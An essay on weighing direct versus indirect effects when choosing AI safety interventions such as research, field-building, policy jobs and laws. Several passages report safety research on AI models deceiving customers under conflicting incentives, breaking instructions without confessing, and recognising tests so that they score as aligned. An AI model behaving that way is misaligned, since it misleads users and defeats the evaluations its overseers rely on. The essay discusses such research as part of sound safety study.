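# Direct and Indirect Effects in Choosing AI Safety Interventions

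## What first-order and second-order effects are

AI safety is work that aims to reduce the risk of artificial intelligence causing serious harm, including human extinction. It covers laws, company policies, grants, training courses, technical research on how AI models behave, and jobs people take in the hope of being useful. Each of these is an *intervention*. Funders and job-seekers can't pursue them all, and they disagree about how to choose. Some look first at what the work itself does to reduce risk. Others give more weight to its effects through other people, such as the researchers it brings in, the standards it spreads, or the influence it gives someone ten years later. A third group thinks these indirect effects are too uncertain to weigh, because nobody can tell whether they help or hurt.

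Two commenters argued the first two positions in July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people in AI safety publish. They were responding to Adam Scholl's essay *Safetywashing* (2022), which proposes that word, modelled on "greenwashing", for presenting a project as better for AI safety than it is. One of them, MathiasKB, had left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament, and had come to suspect that much work in that field only looked like a contribution. MathiasKB wrote that people there tended to justify their work by saying that policy work builds the field, that their particular policy will create better norms, or that they are gaining skills and moving into a position of influence. MathiasKB granted that such benefits were real, but wanted people to be "very sceptical of interventions whose first-order effects aren't promising".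 The other commenter, TW123, found this reasonable but said that people were applying the suspicion too liberally, since "second-order effects are often very large", and gave the example of a billionaire who was then funding AI safety research.

Neither of them defined the terms, and the definitions matter a good deal. The *first-order* or *direct effect* of an intervention is the change in risk it causes if it achieves its own stated aim. A *second-order* or *indirect effect* is a change in risk that occurs because the intervention leads other people, or the same person later, to act differently. MathiasKB's colleagues appealed to second-order effects every time. Their first justification was *field-building*, work that increases the number, skill or resources of people working on AI safety. "Better norms" is *norm-setting*, work that aims to change what companies, researchers or governments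 regard as expected conduct. *Career positioning* is taking a job mainly for the skills, standing or influence it may bring later.

A change in risk should be measured against what would have happened without the intervention, not against last year's risk. This difference is the intervention's *counterfactual impact*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to explain the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, an example it returns to in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If the surgeon had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else. If that person would have saved 95 of the same patients, the surgeon's counterfactual impact is five lives rather than 100. Counterfactual impact can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the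 example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages the person's spine, when the paramedics would have managed a full recovery.

What would have happened anyway should be subtracted from both first-order and second-order effects. A course deserves no credit for a researcher who would have learnt the same things alone, and a laboratory deserves little for a technique that a rival was about to publish. The subtraction is not always large, though. 80,000 Hours came to think it had given too much weight to the argument that someone else would fill a job, because skilled posts often stay empty when a good candidate turns them down.

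### Intention, time and predictability

Writers often mix the distinction between direct and indirect effects with similar ones. A short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, combines several of them. *Indirect long-term effects*, last edited in April 2022, starts with a definition based on time, which covers effects on the long-run future from interventions aimed at the short term. It then uses predictability and intention instead, calling direct effects "relatively obvious and intended" and indirect effects non-obvious, unintended, or both. Its example is the distribution of bed nets against malaria, where fewer malaria cases are a fairly direct effect, and better education and economic growth are more indirect ones.

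Mixing the distinctions does no harm with bed nets, because they all classify the effects the same way, but in AI safety they don't. For example, the organisers of a course that aims to turn mathematics students into safety researchers intend it to lead to more safety research. That is clearly the likely result, and it might come within a year. By the wording of the Forum's entry, the extra research is a direct effect, yet the course is field-building, which MathiasKB lists first among second-order benefits.

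Intention alone doesn't separate direct from indirect effects either, because people often intend their indirect effects. mal_graham's *Indirect effects in longtermism* (2025), a question posted on the same forum by someone working on wild animal welfare, defines indirect effects as those an act has "beyond its intended consequences". That definition would leave out some effects that depend on other people's decisions. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a voluntary safety policy, and on its page about the policy it says it believes such governance should be "exportable". If a rival copies the policy, the effect depends on the rival's decision whether or not anyone at Anthropic hoped for it.

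Defining indirect effects by when they occur causes similar problems. In a 2016 talk, Wiblin (*Transcript*, 2017) treats "flow-through effects", an older name for indirect effects, as the effects of actions on the very long term. Wildeford's *Five ways to handle flow through effects* (2016) uses the term for medium-term effects, long-term effects and anything else a project's first analysis left out. A method for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet could reduce risk quite directly, but only years from now. Indirect effects can also happen quickly. According to *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy.

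In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes an effect's predictability from its directness. She calls an effect foreseeable if one can predict it with reasonable confidence, and adds that foreseeable effects may or may not be direct, and may or may not be close in time or space. For example, when a company hires an official away from a ministry, the ministry's search for a replacement is an indirect effect but easy to predict. It is hard to predict whether a training method that makes today's models more honest will still work on much more capable ones, even though that effect would be direct.

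The definitions matter because a careless one can settle the dispute in advance. If "indirect" means "hard to predict", the claim that indirect effects are too uncertain to weigh is nearly true by definition. If "direct" means "intended", the advice to look at direct effects first rules out almost nothing, since anyone with a plan can claim to have intended its eventual benefits.

### Four interventions and a law

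*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a test in which a model serves customers on behalf of a company whose interests conflict with theirs. Before scoring a model's statements for deception, the researchers check that it knows what the customer is entitled to, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying. Further training aimed at honesty reduced the deception that the incentive produced. This is a first-order effect because the change is in the model itself. If other AI companies read the paper and start training for honesty, the resulting change in risk is a second-order effect.

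By contrast, practically all the value of the course for new researchers is indirect. Even if the course fully achieves its aim and twenty people finish it knowing how to do safety research, the risk from AI is the same the day after the course as the day before. The risk falls only if some of the twenty go on to do useful work that they would not otherwise have done.

A voluntary safety policy at one company has both kinds of effect, and Anthropic planned for both in its own policy. It describes the original version as an "internal forcing function", a way of making the company treat certain safeguards as requirements for launching a model. One direct result was better classifiers, filters that block material relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies, and to inform future laws.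 In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version, lists three original goals for policies of this type: getting developers to move with urgency on reducing risk, trying out practices that regulation could later adopt, and building agreement about what the dangers are. The last two depend on what people outside the company later do.

The direct effect of a junior government post, roughly the position MathiasKB was in, is whatever the holder's briefings and draft amendments do to reduce AI risk, minus what the next applicant's would have done. For most junior posts this must be small. The case for taking one usually rests on what the same person may be able to do later in a more senior post. The definition of a second-order effect includes changes in one's own later conduct to cover cases like this.

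The effects of a law are harder to classify. mal_graham counts slower development of new technologies among the *direct* effects of AI safety regulation, and most people would probably agree. But regulation achieves its aim only if developers change what they do. This is true of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, which require developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. So the effect fits both definitions, since it happens when the law achieves its stated aim and comes about through other people acting differently.

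A sensible rule is to count an effect as first-order if it follows from people doing what the intervention requires, and as second-order if it follows from them doing something more. Compliance with a law is then a direct effect, while a neighbouring state copying the law is an indirect one. Under this rule, someone drafting a bill can apply MathiasKB's test by asking whether the risk would go down if the bill passed and every company obeyed it. If everything a law does were counted as second-order, no law could have promising first-order effects, and all laws, good or bad, would fail the test.

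The same rule helps with technical work that depends on a person acting on its output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate account of whether it broke any instructions. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI says confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, so the risk doesn't fall until somebody reads the confession and fixes the problem. The benefit still counts as direct because the tool is meant to be used that way.

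### What it means for one kind of effect to dominate

People who say that indirect effects should dominate the choice between interventions may mean that indirect effects are larger in total than direct ones, that they differ more between interventions than direct effects do, or that someone can estimate them well enough to guide the choice. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support the others.

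The claim about total size is the easiest to defend. In *Flow-through effects* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it conceivable that the indirect benefits of a donation "swamp the first-order effects", because the people it helps go on to help others. Greaves gives a more extreme example. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays a few strangers by a few seconds. They delay others, and before long the delays have changed which children some couples conceive. The effects of stopping then include everything those children ever do and everything that follows from it. The value of getting one person across a road is tiny by comparison.

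Yet nobody should agonise over whether to help her. There is no more reason to think that stopping leads to the better set of children than that walking on does, so the two possibilities deserve equal credence, and in the expected values of the two acts they contribute exactly nothing to the difference. An effect can be enormous and still be irrelevant to a decision. (Greaves limits this argument to cases with no reason to lean either way. Where there are real reasons on both sides, she thinks the problem is much worse.)

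What matters for a choice is the difference between the options. Write $D$ for the expected direct effect of an option and $I$ for its expected indirect effect, both measured as reductions in risk. Option A is better than option B if

$$(D_A - D_B) + (I_A - I_B) > 0.$$

If the indirect effects $I$ are 1,000 for both options, while the direct effects $D$ are 10 for option A and 2 for option B, the direct effects determine which option is better, even though they are a tiny part of each total.

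Brian Tomasik argues that charities differ in effectiveness by less than people suppose. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on the main measure and charity B scores 1. On three other measures, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. Tomasik uses the totals, 1,030 and 7, to show that A's advantage shrinks from 1,000 times to about 147 times. B's indirect effects add up to six times its direct effect, but they don't affect which charity to fund, because the direct effects differ by 999 and the indirect effects by only 24.

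All this assumes that one adds the two kinds of effect. A reply to Tomasik, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), multiplies them instead. If total impact is $DF$, where $D$ is direct impact and $F$ is a factor for the unmeasured flow-through effects, then $E[DF] = E[D]E[F]$, and a charity with a thousand times the direct impact has a thousand times the total. The reply justifies this step by the linearity of expectations, but linearity is not enough. The equation requires $D$ and $F$ to be uncorrelated, and the conclusion requires $F$ to be the same on average for both charities. Where those conditions hold, indirect effects don't change the ranking, however large they are. Nick Beckstead, commenting on GiveWell's post, similarly thought that indirect effects are generally proportional to direct ones.

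Karnofsky described a case in which indirect effects change which problem is better to work on. Working on problem X has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and working on problem Y has a 0.1% chance of saving a million. Counting only direct effects, Y is better, with 1,000 expected lives saved to X's 100. But if each person saved has a 1% chance of taking on the remaining problem, with the same odds of success, then solving X leads to ten new attempts at Y, which together have about a 1% chance of solving it. Karnofsky concluded that X is roughly ten times better, but this leaves out X's own 10% chance of success. With that included, X is worth about 1,100 expected lives and Y about 1,001, so indirect effects still put X slightly ahead. Beckstead first called this an edge case, but later allowed that it might apply where success is all-or-nothing and changes the world, as seems true of averting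 an AI catastrophe.

The abstract of Wiblin's *Making sense of long-term indirect effects* (2016) describes such effects as both very important and very hard to estimate. The effects of Anthropic's latest policy on other companies are an example. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, hopes that other companies will copy the policy's new public reports on risk, but worries that they will treat its looser commitments as an excuse to weaken their own. Whether the update does good overall depends partly on which happens. The indirect effect may well be larger than the direct one, and GovAI does not claim to know whether it will be good or bad.

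In the 2022 exchange, TW123's reply was about the size of second-order effects, which MathiasKB had already granted were important. That concession is consistent with advising scepticism when the direct effects look poor. To overturn this advice, someone would have to show that indirect effects differ enough between policy jobs to decide the choice, and that the person choosing can tell which job has the good ones.

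## The case for judging by direct effects

People who judge interventions by their direct effects differ in how strictly they do so. The strictest apply a *veto*, rejecting any intervention without a promising direct effect, whatever its indirect effects might be. Others put the *burden of proof* on whoever appeals to indirect effects, so that "it builds the field" counts for little until somebody supports the claim. The least strict use direct effects as a *tie-breaker* between options that otherwise look about equally good.

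MathiasKB's call for scepticism placed a burden of proof on indirect interventions, which is less strict than a veto. A veto would rule out a course for new researchers, however good, because the course reduces no risk by itself. The same course can meet the burden of proof if its organisers can show what their graduates went on to do. The usual arguments for judging by direct effects don't all support an equally strict rule, and some support a weaker one than they seem to.

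### Justifications that fit every job

MathiasKB compared AI policy work that only looks useful to banning plastic straws. Thousands of green initiatives make people feel they are helping, but most don't address the main causes of climate change, so MathiasKB expected the world to go well past 1.5 degrees of warming. People who sincerely care about AI risk could spend whole careers on similar work, and talk of norms, skills and field-building would keep them from noticing.

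Such arguments fit nearly any job. An engineer who helps an AI company build more powerful models gains skills, standing and well-placed friends, but so does a banker. A reason that counts in favour of every option can't help anyone choose between them. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks how hard it is to use a given style of argument to defend something one had already decided on for other reasons. Buterin warns that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". The essay recommends keeping fixed principles that clever reasoning can't override and avoiding incentives that distort one's judgement.

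TW123 thought the comparison with straws was unfair. A simple calculation shows that straws are a very small part of the problem, but the same can't be shown for AI policy, since a more cooperative world would probably be far more careful about developing AI. TW123 added that this doesn't show that policy work is tractable.

That is a good reply to the comparison but a weaker one to the charge of motivated reasoning. MathiasKB can agree that policy as a whole matters enormously. Energy is also a huge part of climate change, but an energy committee can still waste its time. The size of the problem determines how much a good law would be worth, but we can learn very little from it about whether one trainee's briefings make such a law more likely.

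A better objection is that people can stretch claims about direct effects just as easily. In the same discussion, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks promoted "X-Risk Sheets", questionnaires in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. A commenter called Bird Concept compared them to the safety forms in undergraduate psychology classes, which students filled in just before the deadline with answers made to fit whatever they had already done. Bird Concept pointed to a sheet from a recent paper on forecasting, which suggested that the work could help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI will cause. Bird Concept thought one could argue at that level of abstraction that most AI papers reduce the risk. They had reason to be wary, having worked full-time for two years on a forecasting platform that, in their own view, turned out not to matter much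 for making AI safe.

TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, answered that a written claim at least gives critics something definite to attack, whereas in conversation people adjust their story to the listener. This seems right, and it would apply equally to a field-builder or a policy trainee. But it only supports making people spell out their reasons. Someone looking for an excuse may still find a true one, so the risk of motivated reasoning can justify requiring people to prove their case, but not rejecting it outright.

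### Convenient coincidences

Gregory Lewis called a related pattern *suspicious convergence*. In his example, a man argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. This would be quite a coincidence, and his fondness for opera is a more likely explanation for his claim.

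Suppose that someone scores 100 jobs for direct and indirect effects, that both scores follow a normal distribution, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The job with the best direct effects will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on that measure. Its expected score for indirect effects is half as far above the average, at 1.25 standard deviations, and about one job in ten scores higher than that. So the job with the best direct effects will probably have decent indirect effects, but it is unlikely to have the best.

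In AI safety, the coincidence usually appears when a plan fails. Someone takes a policy post expecting to influence a law, finds that the post gives them no say over it, and stays, now calling the post an ideal place to build skills. That may be true, but someone who had set out to build skills would have compared the post with a ministry, a law firm and a research group, and would probably have chosen one of those. Lewis observed that people who reason this way tend to stop once they have found some benefit in the familiar option, before looking for a better source of the same benefit.

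Direct and indirect effects sometimes go together for a reason. Good research can attract students and give its author credibility with governments, so the best direct work might also be excellent field-building. Claiming that a job is best for one purpose and pretty good for another is also much less suspicious than claiming that it is best for both.

A more awkward problem with using this argument to support direct effects is that it applies equally to people who judge by them. Someone who picks the job with the best direct effects and then claims it is also the best job overall has made the same convenient discovery as the man in the opera example. If indirect effects vary more between jobs than direct ones do, that person will usually have picked the wrong job. Suspicious convergence is therefore a reason for distrust when someone's justification changes but their choice of job doesn't,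 and not a reason to prefer direct effects as such.

### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

Field-building is valuable only if someone eventually does the work the field exists to do. *Thoughts on the meta trap* (2016) discusses a warning Peter Hurford gave the effective altruism movement a year earlier. "Meta" work here means promoting the movement in the abstract, in the hope that the people who join will later do good projects. Hurford feared the movement would get very good at growing and neglect to do anything else.

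Suppose each recruiter brings in three people, and all of them become recruiters. After four rounds, the newest generation has 81 people and the risk from AI has not changed. If those 81 then do useful research, the chain has been very successful. But small errors in the estimate compound with each round. If each recruiter actually brings in 1.5 people, the fourth generation has about five people. If each brings in 0.9, it has fewer than one, and the original recruiter would have done better to become a researcher.

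In reality some recruits do direct work and others go back to recruiting. Let each recruiter bring in $m$ people, let a share $d$ of them do direct work, and write $q = m(1-d)$ for the number of new recruiters that each recruiter produces. After $n$ rounds the chain has produced

$$md\,\frac{1-q^{n}}{1-q}$$

direct workers. Take $m = 3$ again. If 80% of recruits do direct work, the total is 4.7 after three rounds and 5.2 after four. If only 10% do, it is 3.3 after three rounds and 9.2 after four. Sending nearly everyone back to recruit is the worse plan over three rounds and the better one over four, assuming there are still people left to recruit.

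So the regress depends a good deal on how much time is left. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, suggested that perhaps half of the people who enter the field in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another asked whether the possible arrival of powerful AI within a few years is a reason to prefer direct work. The grantmaker replied that this counts somewhat against programmes for high-school students, but that older newcomers, including some university students, have often gone from first contact with the field to useful work in under a year. That would leave time for a round or two of capacity building even if powerful AI arrives very soon, though hardly for a long chain.

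Defenders of field-building mostly have short chains in mind. The grantmaker's basic case is that someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on safety has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours similarly expects an hour of such work to enable many hours of direct work. Not all recruits become recruiters. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, the research training programme MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That figure covers field-building as well as other safety work, and the review includes the caveat that MATS is prestigious and may place its people better than most programmes do.

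Still, there are signs of the pattern that worried Hurford. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks many of the people that research and policy organisations are now hiring would have more impact founding field-building organisations or joining them early. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a shortage of people to run such organisations and welcomes a new programme that might train them, which means recruiting people to train recruiters. Research fellowships, many of which accept under 3% of applicants, expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, but the field lacks senior researchers to supervise them. People become senior researchers largely by doing research, so another recruiter of beginners might add much less than the average one has so far.

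These arguments don't justify rejecting every intervention that lacks a promising direct effect. If everyone did that, nobody would teach the next generation of researchers. The regress concerns how many people should do each kind of work, which changes as the field grows. It gives someone considering a particular field-building job a reason to ask who will eventually do the direct work, and when.

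### Hidden failure

A shop that sells things nobody wants goes bankrupt, but an AI safety project can carry on for years without reducing any risk. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post by Luc Brinkman and others, calls this *hidden failure*. The post treats impact as adoption, meaning that people use, cite or fund the work, multiplied by effectiveness, meaning that using it makes the world safer. A lack of adoption is fairly easy to spot. But a project with zero effectiveness has zero impact even if it has thousands of users and plenty of funding, and one with negative effectiveness does more harm as more people use it.

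Field-building seems especially vulnerable to this. According to the post, fellowships have no trouble finding participants, so a full class is weak evidence that a course is good. Enthusiastic feedback isn't much better evidence, since people can enjoy a course and learn a lot without reducing risk.

Brinkman and his co-authors evidently think direct research can also fail in hidden ways, because one of their examples is technically new research that doesn't help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar judgement about some of its own work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. It measured progress by how accurately it could reconstruct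 the activity from those few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what an improvement meant. When the team tested the tools on practical problems, the results were often disappointing. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

The team now recommends *proxy tasks*, concrete problems on which success would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the larger goal. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it could tell it was being tested. When researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The feedback was quick and hard to dismiss, because the tests had stopped working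 and interpretability partly repaired them.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable response to the DeepMind piece, points out that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for. Researchers may also be tempted to choose problems because they offer good feedback. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) accuses most safety researchers of working on what is easy instead of on what might decide whether humanity survives. The essay admits that many people would dispute this, but mostly assumes it is true.

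Experienced researchers find it hard to judge research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had such researchers choose between pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Even then, estimated agreement was 77%, compared with 50% by chance.

Some direct work does much better than this. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of research into making AI safe "enormously challenging", but says researchers can now quantify common failures such as deception and sycophancy. The measurements are good enough for Anthropic to have its model Claude work unsupervised to train other models to score better on them. It is harder to check whether progress on today's measurable failures carries over to much more powerful systems.

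Direct research can fail without anyone noticing, and such a failure also undermines the field-building that supports it. A course that trains excellent interpretability researchers has achieved little if their research doesn't help. Its organisers therefore need evidence about both the teaching and the research, and the number of graduates is evidence only about the teaching.

Field-builders have a decent answer to part of this, which is that people outlast their research programmes. When DeepMind's team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, it kept its researchers and argued that their skills carried over to more useful problems. A course whose graduates spread across ten lines of research loses less when one line fails than a laboratory that works only on that line. This makes the uncertainty easier to tolerate, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the course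 is working.

### "Good things are good"

Preferring direct effects also guards against clever arguments for *not* doing good work. Wei Dai argued that solving the safety problems that company leaders can see may lead them to release dangerous AI sooner, while less visible problems remain. One commenter was suspicious of this form of argument, in which someone claims that nobody should make a plainly good change because people will respond to it badly. The commenter wrote that the standard reply is "good things are good", but didn't quite endorse that reply.

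Judging by direct effects has some merit, because stories about how an intervention might backfire are as easy to make up as stories about how it might build the field. Someone who gave full weight to every story about backfire would never improve anything, since even a better smoke alarm might make somebody careless with candles.

Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same structure. The commenter saw a difference, because capabilities research builds something dangerous whatever other people then decide. Dai replied that a theoretical advance builds nothing, and that even a powerful new model does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. The people who build such models can also say that good things are good. They can argue that everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable, so they should do their part and trust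 others to handle safety.

Dai seems right about the logic. Asking what would happen if everyone did what an intervention requires is a fair test of a bill, but it is far too lenient for a more powerful AI model, because it assumes that the people who were supposed to make the model safe did so. The commenter's distinction holds only as a matter of degree. A company that trains a model to sell it has already planned the release, so fewer further mistakes are needed for its work to cause harm.

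Someone who ignores all indirect effects therefore loses one of the main objections to speeding up AI, which hardly any supporter of this position would want. Scholl had written in reply to MathiasKB that it is surprisingly easy to make things worse by accident in AI safety. Scholl's example was people who work on capabilities at an organisation because its leaders talk about safety, even if it spends little on safety and is trying to advance the technology. A consistent sceptic would ask for evidence of both indirect harms and indirect benefits, and take either seriously when there is evidence for it.

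### What each strength would rule out

MATS is the strongest counterexample to the veto. Its early organisers were students running a training programme that had little or no direct effect. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, told the Coefficient Giving grantmaker that MATS and Redwood had represented different philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that MATS now looks at least competitive. He said a heuristic against working on MATS early "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". One success doesn't show that the average training programme is worthwhile, since people talk less about the ones that failed. But a few large successes can outweigh many failures, and a veto would have ruled out MATS along with the programmes that failed.

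The veto also disadvantages basic research. A commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that anyone could have explained in advance how the work of Newton or Darwin would change the world, and worried that constant talk of impact steers scientists away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that this kind of curiosity produced advanced AI in the first place. Both points seem fair, and together they suggest examining a research project more closely when its direct effect is unclear, rather than forbidding it.

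A burden of proof is much easier to defend, and the risks of motivated reasoning and hidden failure are both reasons for it. To meet it, a policy trainee who claims to be moving into a position of influence might say which post should come next, how many earlier trainees reached it, and what they did there that others wouldn't have done. A researcher should face similar questions. Much of the case for direct effects is a case for effects that somebody can check, and direct effects aren't always the ones that can be checked. MATS could count how many of its alumni still worked on safety, while DeepMind's team couldn't say how much its better scores mattered. Indirect work still usually has more to prove, because the organisers of a course have to show both that they changed what people do and that the new work is useful.

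The tie-breaker is easy to accept, because nothing is lost by choosing either of two equally good options. The usual reason to favour the direct one is that estimates of indirect effects tend to be noisier and so deserve a heavier discount. But the tie-breaker doesn't help very often. For example, if someone is choosing between two traineeships in a parliament, the direct effects of both are close to zero. The veto rules out both posts and the tie-breaker doesn't favour either, so the trainee has to find out what previous trainees in each post went on to do.

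## The case for giving indirect effects more weight

A trainee choosing between two positions can ask where earlier trainees ended up, but some indirect work has no such record to check. If the engineers at an AI company start taking safety more seriously, nobody may ever be able to identify the accident this prevented. TW123 thought people had a general distaste for this kind of work, and in the discussion under Scholl's essay linked to a fuller argument against that distaste, which Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had published earlier that year. Their argument draws on the study of accidents. Others who want indirect effects to count for more rely on a simpler argument about scale, that one person has limited working hours but can recruit other people who contribute their own.

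### Accidents with many causes

Older methods of explaining accidents look for a root cause, such as a cracked valve, and follow the chain of events from there to the explosion. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, make the same argument as Hendrycks and Woodside, and object that such methods assume each cause leads neatly to the next. In real organisations, causes also feed back on one another. For example, managers in a hurry cut inspections, nothing goes wrong for a while, and they conclude that they never needed the inspections. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where a rubber seal failed, but NASA's culture had also come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety.

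If accidents happen this way, asking only how a project directly reduces risk will miss some of their causes. Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes a company that competes so hard with its rivals that it spends less on information security. A powerful model leaks, and somebody uses it to release a deadly pathogen. The race made a pandemic more likely, even though it didn't make anyone release an unsafe product. Someone who looked only at the last step would work on pathogens and overlook the race.

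Hendrycks and Mazeika list these diffuse causes: the attitudes of the people who build a system (its *safety culture*), what their field rewards, the staff and computing power of safety teams, the cost of adding safety features, pressure from competitors, and the good sense of leaders. They quote Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, calling safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Hendrycks and Woodside add the outlook of leading researchers. Experiments on the most advanced AI are so expensive that a few people will decide what to study, and in 2022 most of the likely candidates had little sympathy for worries about safety. Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that money would win them over, since many had chosen university posts over better-paid ones, and thought interesting, well-defined problems were more likely to.

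Hendrycks and his coauthors think work on diffuse causes has to count when choosing interventions. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that second-order effects "are not secondary considerations", and give the example of a good benchmark, which turns a vague concern into a task that a large community of researchers can work on. Hendrycks and Woodside compare diffuse causes to smoking. A doctor often can't say whether cigarettes caused a particular patient's cancer, but quitting is still a good way to avoid cancer.

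This argument only partly answers MathiasKB, because Hendrycks and Woodside use "direct" for effects with a short, simple causal chain, which is narrower than "first-order". A rule that lets any employee halt a launch works through the judgement and courage of many people, but its benefit is still first-order if they use it as intended, so MathiasKB could consistently support it. The argument is stronger where the benefit depends on people doing more than the intervention requires, as with a benchmark that its creators hope will draw in other laboratories. It also counts against applying the burden of proof crudely. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that the case for a piece of research may take real expertise to follow, so a funder who accepts only reasons that a newcomer can grasp in five minutes will turn down some good work.

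Hendrycks and Woodside warn that the looser the connection between a project and its purpose, the more easily the project drifts, especially when the people doing it never cared much about the purpose. Those people may go on improving a benchmark score long after it has stopped mattering. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore want researchers and funders who do care about catastrophic risk to keep checking that the work is relevant, and they still ask for some causal link to the outcome, however roundabout. This concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Many of the people able to do the checking could also be doing direct work instead, which supporters of indirect work tend not to mention.

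### Whether anyone can move them

Even if diffuse causes matter, it doesn't follow that we should work on them, just as the weather's enormous importance to farmers doesn't mean they should try to change it. We also need to know which project would change a given cause, and in which direction.

The evidence about smoking comes from comparing large numbers of people. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that nobody can study AI catastrophes this way, since humanity might not survive the first one, and they think there is no time for randomised trials. They suggest relying on factors that have repeatedly made other dangerous technologies safer.

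*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* reports doubts about this. Much of the advice on safety culture comes from a small group of organisations with very few accidents, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control. Their operators understand the technology almost completely, and their procedures have hardly changed for decades, so they have had time to learn from mistakes. Safety is also part of what an airline sells. AI companies release systems they don't fully understand, replace them within months, and can often make money without being especially careful. Several of the organisations with few accidents have had near misses, and researchers disagree about whether luck or safeguards kept these from becoming accidents.

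If the causes of an accident interact in ways nobody can trace, the effects of trying to change them probably will too. *Complex systems are hard to control* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives examples of well-meant interventions that went wrong. A city builds roads to relieve congestion, and the roads attract so many new drivers that congestion gets worse. A government campaigns for conservation, workers in the affected industries resist, and fashion brands borrow the message to sell clothes. That last example is greenwashing, and Scholl worries that similar "safetywashing" will happen as AI safety gains prestige.

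GPT-4 produced these examples for Steinhardt, and they are sketches, not case studies. One commenter complained that they mostly stop after the first attempt. A city that makes its traffic worse has learned something, and can use it next time. That is a fair point, but it only helps people who can see the result. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a study page for the same textbook, describes a university that banned single-use water bottles, after which people who had forgotten their own bottles bought more sugary drinks. The university could find this out from sales figures. A company that starts a safety-culture programme has no such figures for the risk of catastrophe. It can count how often staff report problems, and then has to guess what the count means. (More reports might mean a more open company or a more dangerous product.)

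Another problem is that safety culture can be hardest to improve where it is worst. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA, a method for finding hazards in a whole organisation as well as its equipment, to the development of AI products. One possible cause of harm it identified was an analyst not having time to review a dataset before launch. The researchers hoped that making such causes explicit would help companies build a safety culture, but they admitted that adopting STPA "demands a company culture that values safety". A company that rushes its analysts is unlikely to give them time for a hazard analysis.

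Some diffuse causes have obvious ways to change them. If a new tool halves the cost of testing a model for dangerous behaviour, it is reasonable to expect more testing, even without a theory of company culture. The size of a safety team and the time it gets before a launch are also easy to observe and fairly easy for a manager to change. Making a field wiser is much harder to plan or check. The complex-systems argument shows that all these causes belong on the list, but a grantmaker still needs separate evidence that a particular project will change one of them.

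### The argument from scale

Scale is a reason to give indirect effects more weight, whatever one's theory of accidents. A researcher might work 2,000 hours a year and can't add many more, whereas someone who brings ten others into the field adds up to ten people's hours. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deceptive behaviour, told the grantmaker Coefficient Giving that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because the training programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. Its organisers helped to create a research organisation that none of them could have staffed alone. Hobbhahn also credited a personal grant, advice from people in the field and early money from philanthropists, so MATS deserves only part of the credit for Apollo.

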